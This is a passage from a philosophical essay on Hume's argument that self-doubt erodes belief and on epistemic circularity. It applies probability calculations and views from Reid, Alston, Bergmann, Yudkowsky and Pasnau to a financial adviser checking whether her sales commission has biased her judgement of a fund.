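The argument starts with sums. The rules of arithmetic are certain, but the people who apply them make mistakes. How far a merchant can trust a long set of accounts depends on the bookkeeper's experience and on how long the accounts are. Even an expert mathematician treats a new proof as merely probable at first. Hume concludes that all knowledge "degenerates into probability", and then asks what happens to probability:

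1. A person judges that something is probable, going by the evidence about the matter itself.
2. She knows that she has made mistakes before, so she corrects this judgement for the weakness of the faculty that made it.
3. Her correction depends on an estimate of how reliable she is. The estimate could be wrong too, so she has to add a new doubt.
4. Even if she decides that the estimate was a good one, this decision is only probable, so it must weaken her original belief still further.
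5. The decision needs the same treatment, and so on without end. Nothing finite can survive an endless series of reductions, so none of her original confidence remains.

Steps 1 to 3 describe fairly well what the adviser has been doing. Step 4 is much more doubtful. Hume gives no separate argument for it, and it fits badly with his own remark, a few paragraphs earlier, that a mathematician grows more confident each time he runs over his proofs, and more confident still when his friends approve of them. These checks raise his confidence even though he and his friends are fallible.

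### Why people go on believing

Hume did not give up his beliefs, and he thought nobody could. "Nature, by an absolute and uncontroulable necessity has determin'd us to judge", he wrote, just as it makes us breathe. After the first correction or two, the thinking becomes strained and unnatural. People can still follow the argument, but it affects them much less than ordinary reasoning does, so their beliefs survive.

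Hume used these corrections to support his theory of belief. If belief were purely a matter of reasoning, the corrections would destroy every belief. He could find no error in them, yet people go on believing, so he concluded that belief is closer to a feeling, which custom produces and reflection can't remove. He also rejected the popular reply that sceptics have to use reason to argue against reason. In his view, the sceptical argument gets its authority from reason, so the two would weaken together until both were gone.

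This is a plausible account of why people stop, but it doesn't help the adviser judge whether she has stopped in the right place. She would tire of the corrections whether the evidence or the commission had produced her belief, and she might tire sooner if she liked the answer. After ten years of selling the fund, believing in it would feel natural and easy in either case.

### Reid's corrupt judge

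Philosophers judged the argument harshly for a long time. David Owen, in *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, quotes David Stove's verdict that it is "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". The classic criticism of step 4 comes from Thomas Reid's 1785 essay, cited here in a modern-English edition, *Reasoning* (Reid 2006).

Reid imagines checking one of Euclid's proofs several times and finding no fault. He then judges that he is very unlikely to have slipped, because the proof is short, he has had plenty of practice, and he has nothing to gain from the result. This judgment is fallible, but it surely makes him more confident in the proof. He compares it to a court's investigation of a witness's character, which makes the testimony more credible when it finds nothing against the witness.

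Reid also accuses Hume of counting the same weakness twice. Sensible people already know they are fallible when they make their first judgement, and they allow for it then. The adviser could easily make this mistake. Her 0.72 already allows for the commission, so she shouldn't reduce it again just because she remembers that she earns one. She needs a new reason, such as evidence that people in her position underestimate their own bias.

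Reid advises anyone who discovers that they had an interest in a decision to go over the evidence again and "place the interest on the other side". The adviser could imagine earning her commission on a cheap fund that tracks the market, and ask what she would then say about the fund she sells now. This is worth trying, though she would be relying on the same judgment she is trying to check.

Reid adds that a corrupt judge may still pass a just sentence, because whether it is just depends on the case, not the judge. Suspicion of the judge should therefore count for less than direct evidence about the case. This is good advice for an appeal court but less useful to the judge himself, and the adviser is in the judge's position. Under Independence, she can't use her own reading of the evidence to show that her reading was fair.

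### Whether reason requires the corrections

Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, objects that nobody has a duty to keep adding corrections. Suppose you have solved a quadratic equation and will lose \$1,000 if your answer is wrong. Someone offers to insure you. Your records show that you get such equations right 95 per cent of the time, so the insurance is worth \$50 to you. If you doubt the 95 per cent figure, you can recount your past results.

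To go up another level, you would need to know how accurate your estimates of your own reliability have been. You might know, for example, from independent marking that they were always 3 points too high, in which case you should use 92 per cent and be willing to pay \$80. But you would still give the same answer to the equation, and you would almost certainly have no records to use in correcting this latest correction. Millican points out that Hume's own method is to judge a way of reasoning by its past results, and endless self-correction has no record of good results. Hume left the argument out of his *Enquiry* of 1748, and Millican suspects that Hume had noticed the problem.

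Defenders of the argument, such as Ted Morris, say that stopping at any level is arbitrary unless judgements at that level are infallible. Millican has the stronger position, since having no further information is a good reason to stop calculating. But this should reassure the adviser less than the person with the equation. The adviser knows that she earns a commission and that people are poor at spotting their own bias, so she has good reason to doubt her first audit and probably her second. After that she has no more information, but she still has reason to worry, because having no record of how accurate her higher audits are doesn't show that they are accurate.

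### The missing term

Even if the corrections went on for ever, her confidence need not shrink to nothing. Many philosophers who put the argument into numbers assumed it would, because they multiplied the probabilities at each level. If each judgement has a 0.9 chance of being right given that the next one up is right, the product is about 0.35 after ten levels and 0.005 after fifty.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2018), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, show that multiplying the probabilities in this way breaks a basic rule of probability. Their example is Maurice, who adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. He may have made mistakes, but two mistakes can cancel out, and multiplying leaves out the possibility that his total is right even though his working is wrong.

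Let $P_0$ be the probability of a claim, $P_1$ the probability that the judgement supporting it is sound, $P_2$ the probability that the judgement supporting that one is sound, and so on. Let $a$ be the probability of the claim if the next judgement up is sound, and $b$ its probability if it isn't. Then

$$P_0 = aP_1 + b(1-P_1) = b + (a-b)P_1$$

The adviser's 0.72 came from a one-level calculation of this kind. She gave the fund a 0.9 chance of being the best if she wasn't motivated and a 0.5 chance if she was. Given that her conclusion was convenient, the chance that she wasn't motivated was 0.54, so the fund's overall chance of being the best was $0.9 \times 0.54 + 0.5 \times 0.46$, or about 0.72.

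For simplicity, suppose that $a$ and $b$ are the same at every level. Then $P_1 = b + (a-b)P_2$, and substituting again and again gives

$$P_0 = b + b(a-b) + b(a-b)^2 + \dots + b(a-b)^{n-1} + (a-b)^nP_n$$

Only the last term depends on the judgement at the top. If $a-b$ is between 0 and 1, that term shrinks towards nothing as the levels increase, and the others add up to

$$\frac{b}{1-a+b}$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, this is $0.2/0.3$, or about 0.67.

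| Levels | Top judgement certainly sound | Top judgement certainly unsound | Multiplying by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| No end | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

After ten levels, the top judgement has a weight of only $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.03, so its soundness hardly matters. Multiplying by 0.9 for ever amounts to setting $b$ at 0. This is the same as assuming that a claim is always false when the judgement behind it is unsound, as if Reid's corrupt judge could never pass a just sentence.

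The philosophers C. I. Lewis and Bertrand Russell both made this mistake. *Fading Foundations*, by Atkinson and Peijnenburg, describes a dispute of more than twenty years between Lewis and Hans Reichenbach. Lewis held that "if anything is to be probable, then something must be certain", because otherwise an endless series of probabilities would multiply down to zero. Reichenbach pointed out the missing term. Lewis replied that the term would make no difference, and challenged Reichenbach to prove that such a series could converge to anything other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without having answered, though the proof takes only a few lines. Russell made the mistake in a 1948 book, and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him.

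Other critics, including Charles Sanders Peirce and W. V. Quine, accepted that the probabilities should be multiplied but correctly noted that an endless product need not reach zero if its factors approach 1 quickly enough. Atkinson and Peijnenburg think this is irrelevant because the probabilities shouldn't simply be multiplied.

They argue that the effect of each further doubt does shrink to nothing. In the second column of the table, the first correction takes 0.07 off the credence, the next 0.049 and the next 0.034. The endless series of corrections adds up to only 0.23. Reid had guessed as much in 1785, when he compared a suspicion, a suspicion of that suspicion and so on to a series of shrinking fractions with a finite sum. Further doubts can even raise a credence. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, $a$ is 0.8, $b$ is 0.3 and Maurice gives the top judgement an even chance.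 His credence is 0.55 with one level, 0.575 with two and 0.6 in the limit.

### What Hume meant by nothing

Some scholars think probability theory is the wrong tool here. Owen and Don Garrett read Hume as describing how a belief loses its force until it is no longer a belief. Owen objects that if the probability of a claim fell to zero, the reasoner would become certain that the claim was false instead of suspending judgement.

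Millican answers this objection by looking at how Hume measured evidence. If $p$ past cases favour a claim and $n$ count against it, Hume's measure of its strength comes to $(p-n)/(p+n)$. Equal numbers on each side give 0, so his zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

The formula can produce this result, but only on a strong assumption. Suppose the adviser would be undecided about the fund if her judgement of it were unsound, so $b$ is 0.5 at the bottom level. Suppose also that $b$ is 0 at every level above, so one unsound audit makes every judgement below it unsound. If $a$ is 0.9 throughout, $P_1$ shrinks to 0 and her credence in the fund settles at 0.5, which is Hume's suspended judgement. The second assumption doesn't fit audits well, because a biased audit can still clear a belief that deserved to be cleared. If $b$ is instead 0.2 at the upper levels, her credence settles at about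 0.77.

*Skepticism about Reasoning* (Roush, Allen and Herbert 2012), a paper on Hume's regress, raises a different difficulty. Standard probability theory gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, so strictly speaking Maurice can't coherently have any doubt about his sum. This is awkward for Hume, who began with arithmetic, but it doesn't affect the adviser's case, because arithmetic alone doesn't make her fund the best.

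### When the top judgement keeps its influence

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call the dwindling influence of the top judgement *fading foundations*. They illustrate it with a bacterium called Barbara, who has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if her mother had it and 0.04 if her mother didn't. If her ancestry goes back forever, the probability that Barbara has the trait is 0.8, and calculating it requires no information about a first bacterium.

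Her family also shows how slowly a foundation's influence can fade. With ten generations between Barbara and a known ancestor, the probability that Barbara has the trait is 0.91 if the ancestor had it and 0.35 if she lacked it. It takes about a hundred generations for the difference to become negligible. The closer $a-b$ is to 1, the longer it takes.

In exceptional cases the influence never disappears. This happens when, going up the series, $a$ approaches 1 and $b$ approaches 0, both faster than $1/n$ shrinks, where $n$ is the number of the level. In one such case that Atkinson and Peijnenburg work out, the probability of the claim approaches

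$$\frac{3}{8} + \frac{1}{2}P_{\text{top}}$$

The claim's probability ends up near 0.375 if the top judgement is unsound and near 0.875 if it is sound, however many levels there are. In the extreme case, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0 at every level, so the judgements are either all sound or all unsound, and the series doesn't determine any probability.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg treat these cases as rare, but the adviser's case may be close to one. She asks about a fund in her first audit and about an audit in her second, so the questions differ. By the seventh and eighth, she would be asking almost the same question twice in the same frame of mind, so if one answer were sound, the other almost certainly would be too. Whether this makes her case exceptional depends on how fast the questions become alike. Even if it isn't exceptional, the influence of the top judgement could take far more levels to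 fade than anyone could work through.

### Where a and b come from

For Barbara, $a$ and $b$ come from counting bacteria in a laboratory. The adviser has to supply her own values. Suppose she reasons that if her judgement of the fund is unsound, she has done no better than picking one of five funds at random. That gives her a $b$ of 0.2. If she uses this value at every level, her credence is 0.67.

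But commission doesn't make people choose at random. If it draws advisers towards expensive funds, an unsound judgement in favour of the fund could leave only a 0.05 chance that it is the best. If she changes $b$ to 0.05 for the fund alone, her credence falls from 0.67 to 0.62. If an unsound audit is just as bad a sign about the judgement below it, she should change $b$ at every level, and her credence falls to

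$$\frac{0.05}{1-0.9+0.05} \approx 0.33$$

So most of the fall in her credence comes from what she assumes about her audits. An adviser who set $b$ at 0.5 throughout would end up at 0.83. All three series converge, and the mathematics doesn't favour any of them. The adviser no longer has to fear that endless doubt will reduce her credence to zero, but she could settle on 0.83 or 0.33 depending on the value she gives $b$, which her commission may have influenced.

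She may be unsure of both $a$ and $b$. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that the limit rises whenever either does, so she can find its range by calculating it with the lowest values of both and then with the highest. If $a$ is between 0.85 and 0.95 and $b$ is between 0.05 and 0.2, her credence in the fund should be between 0.25 and 0.80.

The limit also doesn't show whether her audits fail together. In the earlier example of repeated audits, each had a 0.3 chance of missing the commission's influence. If the misses are independent, whether one audit is sound has no bearing on the next, so $a$ and $b$ are both 0.7 and the series settles at 0.7. In the other version, there was a 0.2 chance that the commission made every audit fail, and otherwise each missed with probability 0.125. Here $a$ is 0.875. If the next audit up is unsound, there is a two-thirds chance that the commission has made them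 all fail, so $b$ is a third of 0.875, or about 0.29. The series again settles at 0.7, although only independent audits could come close to clearing her.

### Which way the errors run

Hume assumed that every new doubt lowers confidence. Roush and colleagues point out that doubting a doubt might be expected to raise it. If the adviser cut her credence because she thought she was biased, and now wonders whether she was too hard on herself, she has a reason to raise it again. If she knows only that she may be wrong, she can't tell whether her estimate was too high or too low.

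In one of their examples, someone is 0.9 confident in a claim. She then comes to think there is a 0.2 chance that she reasoned badly, in which case her confidence should have been 0.6. Her new credence is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6$, or 0.84. In another example, she starts at 0.8 and comes to think there is a 0.3 chance that she reasoned badly. But she thinks any mistake would have made her too cautious, in which case her confidence should have been 0.95. Her credence rises to about 0.85, although she trusts her reasoning less than before.

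The adviser's calculation behaves the same way. Suppose she doubts her 0.3 estimate of the chance that she was motivated, and thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. On average, the probability that she concludes in the fund's favour is still 0.93 if the fund is the best and 0.37 if it isn't, so her credence stays at 0.72. It falls only if she has reason to think that 0.3 is too low. If she raised the estimate to 0.5, for instance, her credence would be 0.63.

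But the adviser does have such a reason, unlike someone who merely knows that people make mistakes. Her commission gives her an incentive to approve the fund and any audit that approves it. Research on the bias blind spot suggests that people err in the same direction when they assess themselves. Hume's one-way series of reductions therefore describes her better than it describes a mathematician checking a proof. Whether her confidence would survive depends on how quickly the reductions shrink.

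Roush and colleagues also restate the regress in terms of ranges. Suppose you are 95 per cent confident that the probability of a claim is between 0.8 and 0.85. You then doubt the endpoints, so you widen the range, then doubt the new endpoints and widen it again. If the widenings don't shrink quickly enough, the range eventually runs from 0 to 1 and you have no idea how probable the claim is. If each widening is half the size of the one before, the range can stop growing well short of that. It could even narrow if you found you had been too cautious. Their third version, which uses repeated recalibration, can also raise or lower your confidence, and it needs a new record of reliability at every step. In all three versions, Hume's result is possible, but logic alone doesn't require it.

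### Whether an endless chain can justify a belief

The mathematics of fading foundations gives some support to infinitism, Klein's view that good reasons can go on for ever. Michael Bergmann objects that nobody has infinitely many beliefs. So if every justified belief must rest on another justified belief, nobody has any justified beliefs. If the supporting belief needn't be justified, an unjustified belief can justify others, which Klein would not want to accept. Klein replies that people have to stop giving reasons at some point ("We get tired. We have to eat."), and that they need to give only as many as the situation demands.

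Atkinson and Peijnenburg offer a more exact reason for stopping, which is that the next level would make too little difference to matter. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, twelve levels are enough to bring the credence within 0.01 of its limit, whatever the top judgement is like. With $b = 0.05$, it takes twenty-six. On their view, justification builds up from all the links together rather than starting at a foundation and passing down the chain unchanged, and the first link's contribution eventually stops mattering.

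However, this shows only that an endless chain can give a claim a definite probability. Atkinson and Peijnenburg require each judgement to make the one below it more probable, so that $a$ is greater than $b$, and they accept that such support falls well short of justification. They imagine a fairy tale in which the power to turn princes into frogs runs in families. Its chain of probabilities could have the same structure as Barbara's and also converge. They say the difference is that someone has measured the probabilities for bacteria, while nothing outside the story supports those in the fairy tale.

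A foundationalist could reply that the measured values of $a$ and $b$ are now the foundations, and that there are infinitely many instead of one. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that we learn from $a$ and $b$ only what to expect *if* something else is true, whereas a traditional foundation is a claim that something is true. They add that anyone who doubts these values can ask for reasons for them too, which starts further chains of reasons.

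This is a reasonable answer for a biologist, who can go back to the laboratory and count again. If the adviser asks why $b$ should be 0.2 and not 0.05, she starts a new chain of her own judgements, with a new $a$ and $b$ that she also has to estimate. To measure them, she would need cases in which she knew whether a judgement and the one above it were each sound.

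## Checking a faculty by its own record

Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, since he will say yes whether he is or not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Reid was making a point about reason, which nobody can show to be reliable by reasoning. The adviser could easily make the same mistake. To learn how often her judgement is sound, she needs cases whose outcomes she knows, and the obvious place to look is her own past. If she rereads the files on 100 old recommendations and decides that 97 were right for the client, she has assessed them with the same judgement she used to make them.

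### The track-record argument

The philosopher William Alston called this *epistemic circularity*, which means relying on a faculty or method in the course of arguing that it is reliable. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, illustrates it with the senses. You look out of the kitchen window and believe that there is a goldfinch outside. A friend checks by looking too. After many such checks, the friend can argue as follows:

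- On Monday you believed that there was a goldfinch outside, and there was.
- On Tuesday you believed that there was a tree in front of you, and there was.
- The same happened in nearly all of several hundred other cases.
- So the beliefs that people form by looking are mostly true.

The friend had to look to know there was a goldfinch. A camera would not remove that need, because someone has to look at the photograph. We could point out that our predictions usually come true and that other observers agree with us, but we learn both by looking and listening. Alston imagines a science of ecology so exact that it could place the goldfinch without anyone seeing it, as astronomers once placed Neptune, but that science would still rest on observations. He calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw on it, and thinks that memory, introspection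 and reasoning are probably basic too.

This differs from an ordinary circular argument, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. None of the friend's premises is about whether eyesight is reliable. He takes for granted that it is, in practice, by believing what he sees.

More surprisingly, Alston thinks the argument can still support its conclusion. If you seem to see a tree in front of you, and have no strong reason to think otherwise, you can reasonably believe that there is one without first showing that your eyes are reliable. So the friend's premises may be reasonable, and he can draw a conclusion from them. Alston has a good argument against demanding more. Suppose an experience could support a belief only together with a justified belief that such experiences are reliable. Then this combination would need a further belief about its own reliability to support it, and so on without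 end.

Alston accepts two limits. First, the argument can't persuade someone who really doubts their eyesight, because that person will also doubt the premises. It can only help people who already rely on their eyes and want to know whether they have any reason to. Second, nobody can argue for everything at once. A person who insists on defending each premise in turn will soon have to use the reliability of eyesight as a premise, which is circular in the ordinary way. Alston compares arguing for a belief to tying it down with rope. We can tie down any belief as firmly as we like, but we can't also tie down the rope, the rope that holds that rope, and so on.

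Like Chisholm, Alston trusts the senses only where there is no strong reason for suspicion. The adviser has reason to suspect her own judgment, because she earned a commission on the sales she is reviewing.

### Roxanne's gas gauge

Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, makes Alston's conclusion harder to accept. Roxanne believes whatever her car's gas gauge indicates, though she has no idea whether it is reliable. To find out, she looks at the gauge. It reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She can also see that the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that it was right this time. She does the same when it reads "half" or "empty". After many such successes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, without ever having checked the tank any other way.

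The gauge does work very well. This makes the case awkward for reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her habit of generalising from many cases are all reliable, so on this view she now knows that her gauge works. Vogel calls her procedure *bootstrapping* and thinks that any theory that permits it must be wrong.

Stewart Cohen showed that the difficulty extends beyond reliabilism. Any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable will also let them use that knowledge to conclude that the source is reliable. Cohen calls this the problem of easy knowledge. We could solve it by requiring people to establish that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it, but they would then face the problem of the criterion and might never learn anything. Most philosophers would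 rather accept easy knowledge than a requirement that could rule out knowledge altogether.

A crystal-ball gazer can use Roxanne's method too, by consulting the ball again to confirm each vision. In a 1993 book, Alston admitted that this makes the track-record argument disappointing. It shows only that if a source is reliable, its record can be used to show that it is, which is "to offer a stone instead of bread". People ask whether a source is reliable in order to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and this argument gives the same result for both.

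### Tests that cannot fail

If Roxanne's gauge had been stuck on "full", she would have recorded a full tank every time and given the gauge a perfect score. Bondy (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, compares this to smelling milk when you have a heavy cold. Sour milk would smell the same to you, so the lack of a bad smell is no reason to think the milk is fresh.

Probability theory gives a simple measure of this fault. To find out how much a test can tell the adviser, she should compare her chance of passing it if her judgement is sound with her chance of passing it if the commission has corrupted her judgement:

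$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{corrupted})}$$

When she passes, she should multiply the odds that her judgement is sound by this ratio. Suppose she starts with a 0.3 chance that it is corrupted, so the odds are 7 to 3 that it is sound. She will approve nearly all of her old recommendations in either case, because if her judgement is corrupted, whatever made the fund look good to her then still does. The ratio is therefore 1 and the odds remain 7 to 3, so her 97 successes are no evidence about whether the commission has corrupted her judgement.

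A review like this can detect other faults. Alvin Goldman points out that if our eyesight went wrong at random, it would produce many contradictory beliefs and we would soon notice. If the adviser were merely careless, she would probably disagree with many of her old recommendations when she reread them. But a commission pushes her in the same direction every time, so it leaves no such contradictions. She may rightly conclude from the files that she is consistent, and mistake this for evidence that she is unbiased.

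Replying to Bondy, Kevin Delaplante and David Alexander object that this reasoning leads to scepticism about everything. If a demon were deceiving all our senses, the world would look just as it does now, so nothing we see could be a reason to believe that there is no demon. That is true, but a ratio of 1 leaves our confidence where it was, so someone who began with almost no credence in the demon can continue to have almost none. The adviser began with a 0.3 chance of corruption, and had evidence for it, so a test that can't change her mind leaves her with a much larger doubt.

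### Replacing feel with client returns

She needs a review that she would probably fail if her judgement were corrupted. Suppose that before opening the files, she writes down a rule. The review counts as a pass if at least half of the 100 clients ended up with more money, after fees, than they would have had in a particular cheap fund that tracks the market. Say that an adviser with sound judgement would pass 80 per cent of the time, since even good advice can turn out badly, and that one with corrupted judgement would pass 20 per cent of the time by luck. The ratio is now 4. If she passes, the chance that her judgement is corrupted falls from 0.3 to

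$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 0.10$$

and if she fails, it rises to 0.63.

Much of this benefit depends on her writing down the rule before she looks at the returns. If she chose the comparison afterwards, she could nearly always find one that made the fund look good. Suppose that choosing afterwards raised the chance of a pass to 0.95 if her judgement is sound and 0.85 if it is corrupted.

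| Review | Chance of a pass if sound | Chance of a pass if corrupted | Ratio | Chance of corruption after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By feel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Client returns, comparison chosen afterwards | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| Client returns, comparison chosen first | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.10 |

The ratio is only 4, despite the 100 cases, because the adviser put most of these clients into the same fund. One good decade for the fund's managers would have made nearly all her recommendations look wise, so her record is closer to one result than to a hundred. If each client's result were a separate test with a ratio of only 1.1, 100 passes would multiply the odds by nearly 14,000.

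The returns and fees are printed on the clients' statements, and anyone who added them up would get the same totals. The adviser still relies on her eyesight and arithmetic, so her check is partly circular, but her commission gives her no reason to doubt either.

Other parts of the review still depend on her judgement. She has to choose the tracker fund, the dates and how to treat clients who sold early. She also has to decide whether having more money is the right measure of success for a client who mainly wanted to avoid losses. The 0.8 and the 0.2 are also her own estimates. If corrupted advisers really pass 40 per cent of the time, the ratio is only 2, and a pass lowers the chance of corruption to 0.18. She could bend any of these choices in her own favour, but they are now on paper, where she can see how changing them would affect the result. When she did the review by feel, she made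 hundreds of small judgements without recording any of them.

Even a very good record wouldn't show that her belief was incentive-robust, because the commission might have drawn her to a fund that happened to do well. Her clients would have little reason to mind, but she would be wrong to expect the same luck from the next fund that pays her.

### Doubting the source

People usually illustrate epistemic circularity with someone who already has doubts. In *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, Sosna (2021) gives the examples of testing an old thermometer by reading it and testing a suspected liar by asking him. Sosna raises the possibility that the trouble comes from the doubt and not from the circularity. Michael Bergmann uses this idea to defend some circular reasoning.

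In one of Bergmann's examples, a juror doubts whether a witness called Hank is trustworthy. Another juror says she overheard Hank say that he is, and the first juror declares the matter settled. Bergmann agrees that this is absurd. The circularity in such cases is *malignant*, because a person who doubts a source loses the right to rely on it and can't use it to regain that right. But the circularity is *benign* when the person neither doubts the source nor ought to. Bergmann argues that anyone who rejects scepticism and thinks some beliefs need no argument has to accept some benign cases. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), he concedes that circular reasoning can't answer people's doubts about their own faculties, but thinks they seldom have such doubts.

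Bondy isn't convinced that doubt makes the difference. Suppose the juror has never doubted Hank, has no reason to, and hears that Hank has vouched for himself. Bondy thinks this still gives him no reason to believe that Hank is reliable. In *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure*, Bondy says more generally that the premises of a circular argument fail to pass their justification on to its conclusion.

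Delaplante and Alexander reply by imagining that someone asks Hank, a stranger in the street, for directions. If Hank said he was bad at directions, we would trust his directions less, so if he says he is good at them, perhaps we should trust them slightly more. Suppose everyone who is good at directions says so, and one in five of those who are bad at them admits it. Hank's claim to be good then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, which makes it weak evidence that he is. Such claims become weaker evidence as people gain more from making them, because fewer unreliable people will admit that they are unreliable. A witness's claim to be honest is therefore weaker evidence when he is protecting himself than a passer-by's claim to be good at directions.

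Bondy also finds it odd that, on Bergmann's view, a sceptic could gain justified beliefs just by becoming less thoughtful and ceasing to worry. The adviser can't gain justified beliefs this way, because Bergmann counts a case as malignant if the person *should* have doubts, even if she has none. She may have felt no doubt about her fund for ten years, but she knew how she was paid, so she should have had some. Bondy notes that a personal stake may be enough to make even Hank's testimony a malignant case.

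So Bergmann's defence, like Chisholm's particularism, does not cover her opinion of the fund. It was never meant for cases like hers, and can only help her recognise that she is in one.

### Examining a mind with itself

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a kind of self-examination that exempts nothing from doubt. He begins his essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* by asking why he believes the sun will rise tomorrow. He has seen it rise thousands of times, but this is a reason only if the future will resemble the past. His best reason for believing that is that it always has. He admits that his justifications eventually become circular.

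Yudkowsky distinguishes checking a faculty by its own record from assuming something and refusing to examine it. He treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question about how well his brain works in practice, and on which sorts of problem. Natural selection gives him some reason for doubt, because brains did not evolve to do mathematics, and some reason for trust, because it would have weeded out brains that were hopeless at reasoning. He has to use his brain to answer the question, but he has nothing else to use. Even if he decided to trust a computer program instead, his brain would be making that decision.

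To show that he isn't defending circular logic, Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". The two sentences support each other, but we reject them because we can't think of any process that would have made the writing on the paper match the mass of a helium atom. He thinks we should test our own beliefs the same way, by asking whether a plausible account of how we came to hold them also explains why they would be true.

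The adviser can ask this question about her review of the old files. The most obvious explanation is that she approved the recommendations in them because she believed in the fund, had sold it for years and was still earning money from it. She would then have approved them whether or not they were good. So if she uses her own mind to examine itself, as Yudkowsky recommends, she should conclude that this review is worthless.

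This is useful advice if she can follow it. Yudkowsky wants people to question their principles "using the full current force of your mind", but Stanovich's research on myside bias suggests that a powerful mind can be just as one-sided as a weak one. Yudkowsky also concedes that people who are determined to defend circular logic will call it a reflective loop. He expects people to tell the two apart by common sense, but the adviser is worried about her own common sense about funds.

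One of Yudkowsky's examples is more helpful than the general advice. He observes that religious people who lose their faith do so with the minds they had as believers. They may notice, for instance, that the God who speaks comfortingly in their hearts can't tell them the hundredth digit of pi. They would hear comforting words whether the voice was God's or their own, but the correct digit would be hard to explain if the voice was their own. Asking for the digit is therefore a test with a very high likelihood ratio, and a believer can try it without first becoming an unbeliever. The adviser could similarly test her judgement on something she could easily get wrong, such as a written forecast of which of ten funds will do best over the next five years.

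### Whether coherence helps

Coherentists have another defence of circular reasoning. They hold that Roxanne comes to know what is in her tank and that her gauge is reliable at the same time, when her beliefs about her tank, her gauge and her eyesight fit together well enough. James Van Cleve objects that she has gone through the same steps, so coherentism changes only when she gains the knowledge and still lets her gain it too easily. Van Cleve and Cohen make a similar complaint against Ernest Sosa, who distinguishes *animal knowledge*, which comes from any reliable faculty, from *reflective knowledge*, which also requires understanding why the faculty is reliable. They object that Roxanne's bootstrapping would give her both kinds.

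Agreement between beliefs can be good evidence if they could easily have disagreed. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that a critical listener can learn something from a witness who testifies at length. A liar who talks for two hours about one evening has many chances to contradict himself. The paper still holds that it is dogmatic to trust a witness just because he says he is reliable, and foolish to confirm a crystal ball by consulting it.

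The adviser could check the many statements in her files to see whether she applied the same standards throughout. Perhaps she told clients after a bad year that one year is too short to judge a fund, and then quoted a single good year in her next sales letter. If she did this 30 times and never dismissed a good year while counting a bad one, she has found evidence of bias without any outside information. Finding no inconsistency would be less informative, because a biased adviser can take care to be consistent.

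### Starting from self-trust

Richard Foley, Keith Lehrer and Linda Zagzebski each make *self-trust* central to their accounts of reasonable belief, though in different ways. Self-trust is reliance on one's own faculties that is not based on prior proof that they are reliable. The idea is appealing because a person who waited for such proof would never start thinking.

Ludwig Wittgenstein compared the things we don't question to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. Crispin Wright develops this into a theory of *entitlement*, on which people may assume without evidence that their senses are reliable, because otherwise they couldn't investigate anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Pritchard objects that this seems to show only that trusting our senses is practical. Sceptics can agree with that and still deny that we have any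 reason to think our senses are accurate. Alston also fell back on a practical defence for a time, arguing that we have no alternative to our firmly rooted ways of forming beliefs, and that any replacements would be just as hard to prove reliable.

This may be the best anyone can do for eyesight or memory, but the adviser has alternatives to her own opinion of the fund, such as the client statements or a salaried analyst's view. Her opinion isn't a hinge, however long she has trusted it, because she could stop relying on it and still be able to think.

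*Bias and interpersonal skepticism* (Pasnau, 2020) is mainly about how people judge each other, but it gives a more general reason to be wary of self-trust. It builds on Jennifer Saul's argument that research on implicit bias, which affects people's judgements without their noticing, should make us stop trusting ourselves as inquirers. Pasnau thinks people are also biased in favour of their own point of view. If so, the feeling that one's own judgement deserves special weight is partly a product of that bias and can't be used to dismiss it.

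Pasnau takes an example from Daniel Kelly and Erica Roedder in which a white professor gives a black student's paper 89 out of 100. The professor has read about racial bias in marking and wonders whether to add a point or two. People correct for optical illusions in this way, but they can use a ruler to find out how large the correction should be. The professor has no way to measure how biased he is with this paper, and he may already have raised the mark without noticing. Pasnau concludes that any correction is likely to be too large or too small, and that the professor will have no more reason to trust a 91 than an 89.

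Another of Pasnau's characters, Adam, has to decide at a department meeting which of two colleagues to believe about a job candidate's behaviour towards women. He finds the man who defends the candidate more convincing than the woman who raised the concern. Gathering more evidence, which is normally good advice, may not help him. Adam has spent his life deciding whose stories to believe, and each decision affected what seemed plausible to him afterwards. If small biases have built up this way, he may misread the new evidence too. Neither trusting himself nor adopting his female colleague's opinion on everything solves the problem, and Pasnau doesn't claim to know what Adam should believe.

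The adviser's ten years of selling the fund resemble Adam's history, since they taught her which analysts to respect and which critics to ignore. She is luckier than Adam or the professor in one way, because her clients' statements record what happened to their money, while nobody can look up the true mark for an essay. The statements are an imperfect measure, since she has to choose what to compare the returns with, but they don't depend on how good the fund seems to her.

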